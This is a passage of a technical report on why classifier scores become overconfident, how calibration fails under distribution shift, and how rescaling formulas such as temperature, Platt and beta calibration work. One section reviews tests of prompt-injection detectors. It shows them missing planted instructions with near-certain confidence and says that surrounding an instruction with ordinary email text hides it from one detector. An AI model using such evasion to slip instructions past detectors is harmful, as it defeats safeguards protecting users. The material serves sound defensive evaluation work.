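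*SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, classifies text as human, AI-polished or AI-generated, but its public demonstration merges the first two classes and flags only text that it judges to be AI-generated. On an outside collection of reviews, it flagged 90–100% of those written by a language model, at most 3% of those written by people and polished by a model, and none of the purely human ones. Users can't mistake a percentage for the share of AI text, and writers who used AI only for polishing are rarely accused.

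Even when users see only a verdict, the operator needs graded scores to set the threshold. SnapJudge separates polished from generated text by the difference between two of its classifier's outputs, using a threshold fitted on examples of polished text. If that difference had varied too little, its developers could not have avoided flagging the polished reviews while still catching the generated ones. People who check the classifier's decisions also need to find doubtful cases, which a confidence limit alone may miss. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, proposes sending an article to a person if the AI's confidence is below 0.65, or if the AI is highly confident but only about 60% of human annotators agree on the label. With polarised scores, the 0.65 limit would select almost nothing, and the comparison with human annotators would have to find nearly all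 the doubtful articles.

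## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Training gives no reason to expect a classifier to score unfamiliar inputs near 0.5, so a review band around 0.5 may miss them. The loss depends only on the training examples, and the function learnt to fit them determines the score of any other input. In the earlier one-feature example, an input at x = 3, well beyond the training data, has a logit of 20.7 after 1,000 units of training time, and its score differs from 1 by about one part in a billion.

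### Moving away from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks behaves in the same way. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. It divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its logit is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant.

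Take an input x and multiply all its features by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit is

z(αx) = sα + b

where s and b are fixed numbers for that direction. Unless s is exactly 0, the logit grows without limit in one direction or the other, and the score approaches 0 or 1. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the weights, and under it s is 0 for a negligible share of directions.

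If s = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, the score is 0.982 at α = 10 and 0.9999992 at α = 30. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers both scores, but the score still reaches 0.9999992 at α = 58, so temperature scaling can't prevent the effect.

Hein and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the classifier of handwritten digits and 28.1 for the one of house numbers. Pixel values have a maximum, so most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, and the theorem does not apply directly to pictures. But after the researchers cut the values back to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the noise images still had a confidence above 95%.

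Ordinary unfamiliar pictures produced less extreme scores. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Some classifiers give less confident scores on inputs far from their training data. A radial basis function network compares an input with stored examples whose influence fades with distance, so the classes get equal scores when all the examples are far away. This is one reason developers use distance to the training data as a remedy for confident errors.

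*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found a different pattern in ordinary networks. As inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards the constant output that would give the lowest average loss on that data. For a yes/no classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss, that constant is the share of positives in the training data. This drift can still produce confident errors. If 2% of a detector's training examples were attacks, the score of an unfamiliar attack would tend to drift towards 0.02, which looks like a confident "harmless".

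Neither result settles how current text detectors behave. Most are transformers, whose attention and normalisation layers fall outside the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Separately, detectors can be confidently wrong because their "harmless" class covers everything that isn't an attack. If a new kind of attack contains none of the clues the detector learnt to recognise, it gets the same score as ordinary text.

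### Calibration under shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a classifier receives in use and those used for training and testing. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made an early large comparison of how reliable confidence scores remain under such shifts. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew, for every method of estimating uncertainty they tested. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worked on clean and slightly distorted ones, but its calibration error rose considerably with stronger distortion.

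In one test, Ovadia and colleagues used 37 million records to predict whether someone would click on an online advertisement, a yes/no task. They simulated a shift by replacing a growing share of the category values in the records with random ones. On this task, temperature scaling made the probabilities less accurate. Averaging ten separately trained networks held up best in most of their tests, although these averages also lost calibration as the shift grew.

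Hekler and colleagues later found that distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in both older and newer image models. The older models were already overconfident, and their ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 on a second, separately collected ImageNet test set. The newer models were underconfident on familiar images, so the shift improved their calibration, and their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037. Temperature scaling removed this initial underconfidence, and on the most heavily distorted images it raised the ECE of one newer model, EVA, by 0.034.

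*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) confirmed on satellite image models that a fixed temperature can fail to help on unfamiliar inputs. One model's ECE on cloudy images was 0.403 with a temperature fitted on clean images and 0.400 without temperature scaling.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, two of them binary, with realistic shifts such as a change of hospital scanner. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped further. For a single model, the most effective change was to add a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to rescale its scores. However, changes that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar inputs.

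Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers tested on input shifts that nobody designed to fool them, whereas attackers choose their inputs to get past a detector.

### Prompt-injection detectors that miss with near certainty

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three public prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a standard benchmark. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021 respectively, so the larger Prompt-Guard-2 scored 99% of the harmless prompts below 0.004.

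Biswas then applied the same thresholds, unchanged, to five test sets. The first was the original benchmark of direct prompts. Two others contained instructions planted in emails and tables. These were either scams and misinformation or "hijacking" instructions that change how the assistant answers, for example by making it reply in code or in another language. The fourth contained jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. The fifth contained only harmless prompts with words typical of injections.

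To measure how confident a detector is about the attacks it misses, Biswas defined severity as

S = (1 / |M|) · Σ (1 − p), summed over the missed attacks M

If a detector misses three attacks and scores them 0.010, 0.003 and 0.002, the severity is 0.995. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, followed by the severity.

| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) |
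|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 54.8%, 0.999 | 53.2%, 0.999 | 83.7%, 0.996 |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65.0%, 0.995 | 21.7%, 0.998 | 90.0%, 0.996 |
| Hijacking instructions in documents | 69.3%, 0.993 | 69.3%, 0.998 | 96.7%, 0.996 |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6%, 0.995 | 1.0%, too few misses | 8.3%, 0.990 |

The miss rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.97, while severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00. Severity varied so little partly because of how it is defined. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so severity can't fall below 1 − t, which is 0.996 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas points this out and notes that the missed attacks mostly scored well below the thresholds. Their average scores, calculated from the table, are between 0.001 and 0.010, about half the threshold or less. The example review band in the previous section started at 0.05, so reviewers would not have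 seen any of these attacks.

Some of the planted instructions that the detectors missed might never have worked anyway. To check this, Biswas ran the document attacks against two language models that had no other defence. For ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2, 38–44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37–46% of the caught ones, so the missed attacks were about as dangerous.

A separate experiment tested what the detectors react to by presenting instructions with harmful and innocent wording, each both on its own and inside a document. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 gave harmful wording an average score of 0.105 on its own and 0.072 in a document, and innocent wording 0.001 and 0.005. It reacted to harmful wording but hardly at all to whether an instruction had been planted. This fits its results in the table, where it missed far more of the hijacking instructions than of the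 scams.

ProtectAI-v2 fits this explanation less well. Innocent wording scored higher than harmful wording on its own (0.523 against 0.226), but only 0.070 inside a document. Biswas traced the drop to the surrounding text. An innocent-looking instruction scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary harmless text, and 0.600 when surrounded by meaningless filler of the same length. An attacker could therefore use a normal email to hide an instruction from the classifier.

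Biswas also asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether each input contained an injection, and used its token probability as the score. At its fixed threshold, the model missed 80.5% of the hijacking instructions, with a severity of 1.000. But its scores ranked most of these attacks above harmless documents, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.909, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an area of 0.625, and ProtectAI-v2 had 0.424, which is worse than chance. Even with new thresholds set on the harmless documents, the three detectors missed 68% to 100% of the document attacks.

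In the study, the detectors' confidence did not drop on less familiar attacks, so their scores gave no warning. The study can't show that distribution shift causes the extreme confidence, because the detectors were just as confident about the attacks they missed on the original benchmark. It also used only one source of direct prompts and one source of document attacks, BIPIA, and the planted instruction always came at the end of the document.

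### How rare attacks disappear from the ECE

The usual calibration test can overlook these errors. Biswas calculated the ECE from the attack score instead of the confidence, so it compares each bin's mean score with its share of attacks. Suppose that m missed attacks with scores near 0 fall into a bin of n inputs, the rest of them harmless. They raise the bin's share of attacks by m/n. The bin has a weight of n/N in the total, where N is the number of inputs, so the misses add at most

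(n / N) · (m / n) = m / N

Ten confident misses among 10,000 inputs add at most 0.001 to the ECE. If those ten are the only attacks in the test, the detector has missed every attack. On the same test, a detector that gives every input a score of 0.001 has an ECE of exactly 0, because 0.1% of the inputs are attacks.

Calculating the ECE on attacks alone removes this dilution. Every attack has the label 1, so the ECE is then 1 minus the attacks' mean score. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model on scams and misinformation, the ECE was 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 on attacks alone. The test contained 60 attacks among 838 inputs, and 0.907 × 60/838 is 0.065, so dilution explains almost all of the difference. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, the same attack scores would add only about 0.0009 to the overall ECE.

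However, the 0.907 figure does not measure calibration in the ordinary sense. The detector that scores every input 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, yet its ECE on attacks alone is 0.999. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 also caught 78% of these 60 attacks, because its threshold was only 0.004. Its scores ranked the attacks fairly well but were far too low to read as probabilities of an attack. The 0.907 figure is most useful when reported with the miss rate.

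### Deepfake detectors and new generators

Detectors of faked images and video are often used on output from generators that did not exist when the detectors were trained. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) studied three detectors trained on face swaps: Xception, EfficientNet-B4 and a vision transformer based on CLIP. Each scored frames from 20 or 21 generators, which gave 61 pairs of detector and generator. Some of the generators swap faces, and others animate a face or create one from nothing.

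Across the pairs of detectors and generators, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 and the ECE from 0.02 to 0.58. The less well a detector separated a generator's fakes from real frames, the worse its calibration, with correlations between AUC and ECE of −0.98, −0.98 and −0.95 for the three detectors. The ECE reflects confident misses here because 83% of the test frames were fake. The correlations stayed strong (−0.95, −0.99 and −0.85) when Biswas balanced real and fake frames.

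Biswas then fitted a calibrator, a rule that converts scores into probabilities, to Xception's scores on six face-swap generators similar to its training data. This calibrator stayed fixed, to represent what an operator has when a new generator appears. For comparison, Biswas also fitted a separate calibrator on labelled frames from each generator. The table shows four of the generators.

| Generator | Area under ROC curve | ECE of raw scores | ECE with frozen calibrator | ECE with generator's own labels |
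|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 0.943 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| DDIM | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| DiT | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.015 |
| PixArt | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.514 | 0.024 |

The frozen calibrator had an average ECE of 0.033 on generators whose frames Xception ranked well (AUC above 0.85) and 0.451 on those whose frames it ranked badly (AUC below 0.60). Recalibrating with labelled frames from the new generator brought the ECE to 0.060 or less for all 61 pairs, and about 100 frames were usually enough. Recalibration doesn't improve the ranking, though, so where Xception can't rank the frames, the calibrated score is about the same for all of them.

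An earlier version of the paper claimed that even a generator's own labels could not fix calibration. Biswas traced this claim to the way the code handled tied scores. A calibrator that returns 0.838 for every frame, on data with 83.0% fakes, has a true calibration error of 0.008. The code reported 0.268 because it split the tied frames into bins in file order, and the file grouped real and fake frames separately.

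Unfamiliar generators did affect Xception's scores, which were less extreme, with a higher average entropy, on generators that it ranked badly. Average entropy almost perfectly separated the 14 generators on which the frozen calibrator had an ECE above 0.1 from the other seven, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. Confidence was a much weaker guide to errors on individual frames. When Xception answered only the 40% of frames it was most confident about, 20.6% of its answers were wrong, compared with 33.4% on all frames.

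Biswas tested the frozen calibrator with only one detector and one set of fitting data, and the newest generators in the study date from 2024. But an independent experiment found a similar failure. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on four of five ways of faking faces and tested them on the fifth. A standard image network trained without FaceSwap got only 18% of the FaceSwap test set right. Its average uncertainty, measured by entropy, was 0.193, roughly the entropy of a single score of 0.95. The same kind of network trained on FaceSwap was right 94% of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.097. Uncertainty was therefore about twice as high without FaceSwap training, but still far too low for a detector that was wrong about four times in five.

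In the same test, FakeCatcher, a detector that looks for signs of blood flow in the face, got 83% right but had a higher uncertainty of 0.225. Choosing the detector with the lower uncertainty would therefore have meant choosing the less accurate one. Kose and colleagues used a dataset with only 1,000 videos for each method, and its fakes are older than those now circulating.

### What a test set needs

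To reveal confident errors, a test set needs positives from sources that were not used to train the detector or set its threshold. Developers can do this with data they already have by leaving out one source at a time, as Kose and colleagues did. The test inputs should also have the same form as the inputs the detector receives in use. Biswas first scored planted instructions on their own, then discarded the results because a deployed detector receives the whole document.

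The test set also needs harmless inputs from the same new sources. Biswas trained a classifier on direct prompts, and it flagged nearly every document, including the harmless ones, so it would have looked almost perfect on a test with only attacks. Some of the harmless inputs should resemble attacks, because detectors can also confidently flag harmless text. At their fixed thresholds, the three released detectors flagged between 13% and 46% of the harmless prompts with words typical of injections, and Shire and Kim's benchmark exposed similar false alarms in their own detector.

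One unfamiliar test set is not enough to show which detector is best. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several types of detector on several such sets, and the best detector changed from one set to the next. Transformers were strongest overall, but a simple word-based model was unexpectedly competitive on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

The labels also need checking. BIPIA includes harmless planted instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, and a detector is arguably right to give these a low score. Biswas counted them as attacks, which partly explains why severity came out near 0.99.

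The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 22% of scam and misinformation attacks, but with only 60 attacks in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 33%. Biswas reports severity only when there are at least ten misses. Severity also needs to appear next to the threshold, because a severity of 0.996 is automatic at a threshold of 0.004, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would mean the missed attacks scored far below the threshold.

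## Rescaling the score

The easiest remedy for polarised scores is post-hoc calibration, which uses a formula to replace each score with a more accurate probability. The classifier stays the same, so anyone with its scores on some labelled examples can fit the formula. Calibration helps only when the scores are too extreme for the classifier's accuracy but still rank the inputs by how likely they are to be positive, so an operator should check both conditions before choosing a formula.

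### Looking inside the peaks

Checking whether rescaling can help requires labelled inputs not used in training, and works best on logits. The operator first counts the distinct values and finds the share of inputs with the most common one. If most inputs share a single value, rescaling can't separate them. The operator then plots the logits of right and wrong answers as two histograms, because scores between 0 and 1 may put both groups in one thin bar at the edge even when their logits differ widely. Finally, the operator divides each peak into groups by logit and counts the errors in each group.

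Suppose three detectors each give 1,000 inputs a logit between 5 and 15, so the probability prints as 0.99 or 1.00. Each row of the table covers 200 of these inputs.

| Logit | Errors, detector A | Errors, detector B | Errors, detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 1 | 36 | 18 |
| 7 to 9 | 0 | 24 | 19 |
| 9 to 11 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| 11 to 13 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 13 to 15 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

Detector A's extreme scores are right and don't need rescaling. Detectors B and C both make 90 errors, far more than their scores imply. B's error rate falls as the logit rises, from 18% in the lowest-logit group to 3% in the highest, so its logits can be used to measure doubt. C's error rate is about 9% in every group. A formula could lower all of C's scores to 0.91, which would be correct on average, but a reviewer would still not know which inputs to check first.

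The operator should check each peak separately, because a detector can be reliable when it labels an input harmless and overconfident when it labels one an attack. The operator should also check each source of inputs separately, since Shire and Kim's detector was reliable on ordinary prompts but not on harmless ones that resemble attacks.

An unstable threshold is another sign that few scores fall in the middle. Shire and Kim trained this detector five times from different random starting points and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, yet the five versions performed almost equally well on the test set. When hardly any inputs score between 0.01 and 0.9, any threshold in that range gives nearly the same decisions.

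Raw confidence is often more informative than it looks in a histogram. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods for spotting image classifiers' errors under many kinds of distribution shift. The simplest method, using the probability that the classifier gave to its chosen class, performed best overall.

### Scores that round to 1

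Computers store scores in formats with a limited number of digits. Between 0.5 and 1, a format with m fraction bits can represent numbers that are 2^(−(m+1)) apart. A score rounds to exactly 1 if it is less than half a step away, so if 1 − p is below 2^(−(m+2)). For large logits, 1 − p is very close to e^(−z), so the score rounds to 1 when

z > (m + 2) · ln 2

| Format | Fraction bits | Largest score below 1 | Logit above which the score is 1 |
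|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.99609 | 6.2 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.99951 | 8.3 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.99999994 | 17.3 |

These limits assume that the software calculates the score exactly and rounds only the result. If it also calculates 1 + e^(−z) in the same format, the score reaches 1 at slightly lower logits, about 5.5, 7.6 and 16.6.

Scores near 0 keep their detail because representable numbers are closer together near 0. In bfloat16, a logit of 12 gives a score of 1, but a logit of −12 gives 0.0000061, which the format can distinguish from 0.0000055. A detector that returns only the probability of an attack therefore loses the differences among the inputs it is most sure are attacks. Float16 has a narrower range and rounds scores to 0 at logits below about −17.

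The simplest solution is to store the logit. If the software returns only probabilities, storing the probabilities of both classes also works, since the smaller one keeps its precision. With p = 1 for "attack" and q = 0.0000061 for "harmless", the logit is ln(p/q) = 12.0. Rounding to a fixed number of decimals loses precision equally near 0 and near 1, so a service that returns four decimals gives 1.0000 for every logit above 9.9 and 0.0000 for every logit below −9.9.

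Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, studied such ties in models that score how relevant documents are to a search query. For one query, a model running in bfloat16 gave its five highest-scoring documents a score of exactly 1, and at least 19 others shared 0.99609375. Converting the logits to float32 before computing the scores, which takes one line of code, separated the top five, with scores from 0.99948 down to 0.99914. On one test set, the order of tied documents could change this model's result by 38 points out of 100 before the conversion, but by only 1.2 points after it.

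The conversion can't restore precision that the logits have already lost. In bfloat16, adjacent values between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart. Among 1,000 documents per query, Yang and colleagues counted an average of 444 distinct scores in bfloat16, 484 after the conversion, and 999 when the whole model ran in float32.

How much rounding matters depends on what the operator needs from the scores. Jaeger and colleagues warn that even 32-bit rounding can erase the ranking of errors among very confident answers, and they advise calculating in 64 bits. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperature scaling to image models' raw logits and to their float32 probabilities, and the resulting Brier scores (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) were the same to the fifth decimal. Both findings can hold, because a few saturated inputs barely change an average but can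 include the rare errors that a strict threshold must separate from right answers.

### Formulas with one to three fitted numbers

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number:

q = σ(z / T)

σ is the logistic function and q is the new score. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them outwards. The usual procedure chooses the T that gives the lowest log-loss on a labelled calibration set. Software often searches for α = 1/T instead, because the loss has a single minimum in α. At that minimum,

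Σ z_i · σ(α z_i) = Σ z_i · y_i

where y_i is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Suppose a calibration set has 100 inputs with a logit of 6, of which 82 are positive, and 100 with a logit of 12, of which 95 are positive. The right side is 6 · 82 + 12 · 95 = 1,632. At T = 4 the left side is about 1,634, so the best T is very close to 4. The two logits become 1.5 and 3, and the scores change from 0.998 and 1.000 to 0.82 and 0.95. The same formula spread out the crowded token probabilities of the language models described earlier.

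Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, and it treats both peaks alike. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older type of classifier, adds a shift:

q = σ(a·z + b)

Fitting again minimises the log-loss, now over a and b. The formula is exact if the logits of positives and negatives are normally distributed with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation s, because the log-odds are then linear in z with slope (μ₁ − μ₀)/s². For example, if the mean logits are 8 for positives and −8 for negatives, and s is 8, the slope is 16/64 = 0.25. With equal numbers of each class the shift is 0, so this is temperature scaling with T = 4.

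If the two spreads differ, the log-odds also contain a z² term. Quadratic scaling fits the coefficient of this term as a third parameter. But its curve can bend back, so an extremely high logit can get a lower probability than a moderately high one.

Some software applies Platt's formula to the probability p instead of the logit, which works badly for polarised scores. Logits of 6 and 12 correspond to probabilities only 0.0025 apart, so the formula gives them nearly the same result. In Berta and colleagues' tests on binary image classifiers, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.034 when fitted to logits, compared with 0.011 when fitted to probabilities.

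Beta calibration, from 2017, can correct the two peaks by different amounts:

q = σ(a · ln p − b · ln(1 − p) + c)

Near p = 1, ln p is almost 0 and −ln(1 − p) is almost z, so the new logit is about bz + c. Near p = 0, it is about az + c. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, a logit of 12 becomes 3, while a logit of −12 stays at −12. This suits a detector whose "harmless" verdicts are reliable and whose "attack" verdicts are overconfident. If a equals b, the formula is the same as Platt scaling on logits. The formula uses ln(1 − p), which is undefined for a score that has rounded to 1, so these scores need both class probabilities too.

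### Replacing scores with observed frequencies

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and gives each input the share of positives among the calibration examples in its bin. On polarised scores, ten bins of equal width put nearly all inputs in the first and last bins, so most inputs get one of two values. Ten bins with equal numbers of examples avoid this but still allow only ten values.

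Isotonic regression determines its steps from the data by finding the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest total squared error against the labels. The algorithm sorts the calibration examples by score, starts with each example's own label and averages neighbours wherever a value is higher than the next one. If six examples have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score, the third and fourth are in the wrong order, so both become 0.5 and the result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

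In the example, six different scores have become three values, so inputs that the classifier could tell apart are now tied. Some of the new scores are also exactly 0 or 1, which is the problem the operator wanted to solve. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the scores, but overfits more easily than Platt scaling. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) adds that the ties it creates can disrupt the ranking when the calibration set is small.

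Two variants reduce these problems. Centred isotonic regression places each averaged value at the middle of its group and draws straight lines between the groups, which removes most ties. Venn–Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice for every new input, once with the input added to the calibration set as a negative and once as a positive. The two fits give the input probabilities p₀ and p₁, and its new score is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). Suppose the nine highest calibration examples are positive, the next is negative, and a new input scores above them all. Isotonic regression gives the new input a probability of 1, while Venn–Abers calibration gets p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 1 and returns 0.91.

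### Which methods work best

Berta and colleagues compared 19 calibration methods on 1,159 combinations of a yes/no task and a classifier. The table shows the average improvement in Brier score, multiplied by 100, for six of the methods. A negative number means the method made the Brier score worse on average.

| Method | Older models, tables of data | Newer models, tables of data | Image networks |
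|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Binning, equal counts | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

The image networks gained about ten times as much as the models for tabular data, whose average gains were too small to distinguish from zero. However, the benchmark has only 13 image combinations, from three datasets, and no text classifiers. The differences among the first three methods are small, so someone with a polarised text detector could reasonably start with any of them.

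The comparison also shows how a calibration measure can mislead. On the older models, equal-count binning improved expected calibration error (ECE) the most but had the worst Brier score. Berta and colleagues explain that ECE uses bins, which favours methods that bin the scores, and that it does not measure any loss of ranking.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five methods on 21 classifiers and measured log-loss, which punishes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Venn–Abers calibration reduced log-loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in half. Isotonic regression slightly increased log-loss, as one would expect of a method that can return exactly 0 or 1. The strongest classifiers seldom benefited from any of the methods. Part of the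 harm may come from the test itself, because setting examples aside for calibration left fewer for training.

### What a formula leaves unchanged

A function of the score alone can't separate two inputs with the same score, because it gives both the same output. If the function is strictly increasing, it also keeps the scores in the same order. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and beta calibration with positive a and b are all strictly increasing, so they don't change metrics that depend only on this order, such as recall at 1% false positives.

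Berta and colleagues state the same limit in terms of refinement error, the doubt that remains once the score is known. No function of the score can reduce this error. A one-to-one function leaves it unchanged, and a function that merges scores can increase it.

Platt scaling can change the order of confidence because it can shift the logits. Logits of −3 and 4 give confidences of 0.95 and 0.98, so the first answer is more doubtful. If Platt scaling shifts both logits by −2, they become −5 and 2, and the second answer is now more doubtful. This changes which answers a selective prediction system sends to a person, and it can improve the risk-coverage curve if the classifier was overconfident when predicting one of the classes. An operator could get the same result by setting a separate threshold for each class on the raw logits.

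Shire and Kim's test of temperature scaling shows how much stays the same in practice. They fitted a temperature to two prompt-injection detectors, based on the language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, using 3,989 labelled prompts similar to the training data. They averaged the results over five training runs of each detector.

| | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
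|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | – | 2.02 | – | 1.82 |
| ECE | 0.0114 | 0.0052 | 0.0114 | 0.0049 |
| Brier score | 0.0116 | 0.0108 | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |
| False alarms on hard harmless prompts | 38.3% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Rescaling could not change the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Among thresholds that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or more, the lowest false alarm rates on the hard prompts from public datasets averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT. Even when Shire and Kim used the hard prompts' labels to choose DeBERTa's threshold, every threshold that caught at least half of the attacks gave a false alarm rate of at least 15.5% on the full set.

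Rescaling also left the scores on these prompts misleading. A harmless prompt with a raw score of 0.999 still gets 0.97 after its logit is divided by 2.02. The temperature reflects how often the detector is wrong on ordinary prompts, where such a score nearly always means an attack. Platt scaling could shift the logits down far enough to clear these prompts, but like a higher threshold, this would let real attacks through.

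### What rescaling improves

Accurate probabilities make the other uses of a score possible, even without a better ranking. In the earlier example of costs for missed attacks, false alarms and reviews, review was the cheapest option for inputs with a probability of attack between 0.05 and 0.5. With T = 4, this band covers raw logits from −11.8 to 0, or raw scores from 0.000008 to 0.5. An attack with a raw score of 0.001 would have passed without review, but its new score of 0.15 puts it in the band. The operator could have found the same raw limits by testing thresholds on labelled data, but would have had to repeat the search whenever the costs changed. With calibrated scores, the operator can calculate the limits directly from the costs.

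Rescaled scores are also easier to display. A reviewer can see where to start when three results are scored 0.82, 0.91 and 0.95, but not when all three are shown as "100%".

### Correcting for the base rate

Calibration holds only for the mix of positives and negatives in the calibration set. Developers often collect about as many attacks as harmless inputs (53% of Shire and Kim's training prompts were attacks), but attacks may be rare in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is an attack are the prior odds (the odds before seeing the evidence) multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In a balanced set, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so a calibrated score of 0.99 means that the evidence favours an attack by 99 to 1. If 1% of the inputs in use are attacks, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

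On the logit scale, the correction is a constant. If π is the share of positives in the calibration data and π′ the share in use,

z′ = z + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

The table shows what calibrated scores from balanced data mean at three lower base rates.

| Score on balanced data | 10% positives | 1% positives | 0.1% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
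| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The correction keeps the ranking but can spread a peak near 1 over the whole scale. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds but can enlarge the error in the probability. Suppose a score of 0.99 should have been 0.973, an error of 1 in the log-odds but only 0.017 in the probability. With 1% positives, the corrected score is 0.50 when it should be 0.27. Overconfident scores therefore need rescaling before this correction.

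The correction can't change scores of exactly 0 or 1, because their odds are zero or infinite. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found this with one of its models, which sometimes gave the correct answer a probability of zero. An input whose score has rounded to 1 would stay at 1 no matter how rare attacks are.

An operator who doesn't know the base rate in use can estimate it from a small labelled sample. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses the constant so that the average corrected score in the sample equals the sample's share of positives, and then keeps it fixed. Collecting the labels takes time when the true answers arrive late, as with a patient's condition after two years. Without labels, an operator can use expectation–maximisation (EM), which corrects the scores with a guessed base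 rate, takes their average as the next guess and repeats. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models*, the estimates got worse as the scores became less well calibrated, but they remained much closer to the true rate than without correction.

The constant is right only if positives and negatives each look the same in use as they did in the calibration data. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested changes in the base rate alone and found that a fitted slope and shift, combined with weights for the new base rate, was the only method that stayed well calibrated throughout. New kinds of attack break the assumption that each class looks the same, and no constant can correct for them.

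### How much labelled data the fit needs

A formula with one or two fitted numbers needs few labelled examples. Biswas's deepfake detectors usually needed only about 100 labelled frames. In the example with 200 inputs and a temperature of 4, the standard error of T is about 0.5, and four times as many inputs would halve it. Isotonic regression and binning need more examples because they estimate each step separately. If a bin has one error among 20 examples, its observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

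The number of errors matters more than the number of examples. If a peak has a true error rate of 1%, 300 labelled inputs from it contain only about three errors, too few to show whether the errors have lower logits. If the calibration set contains no errors, the log-loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fitted formula makes the scores even more extreme. Developers therefore can't fit the formula on the training data, where a large network may have no errors left.

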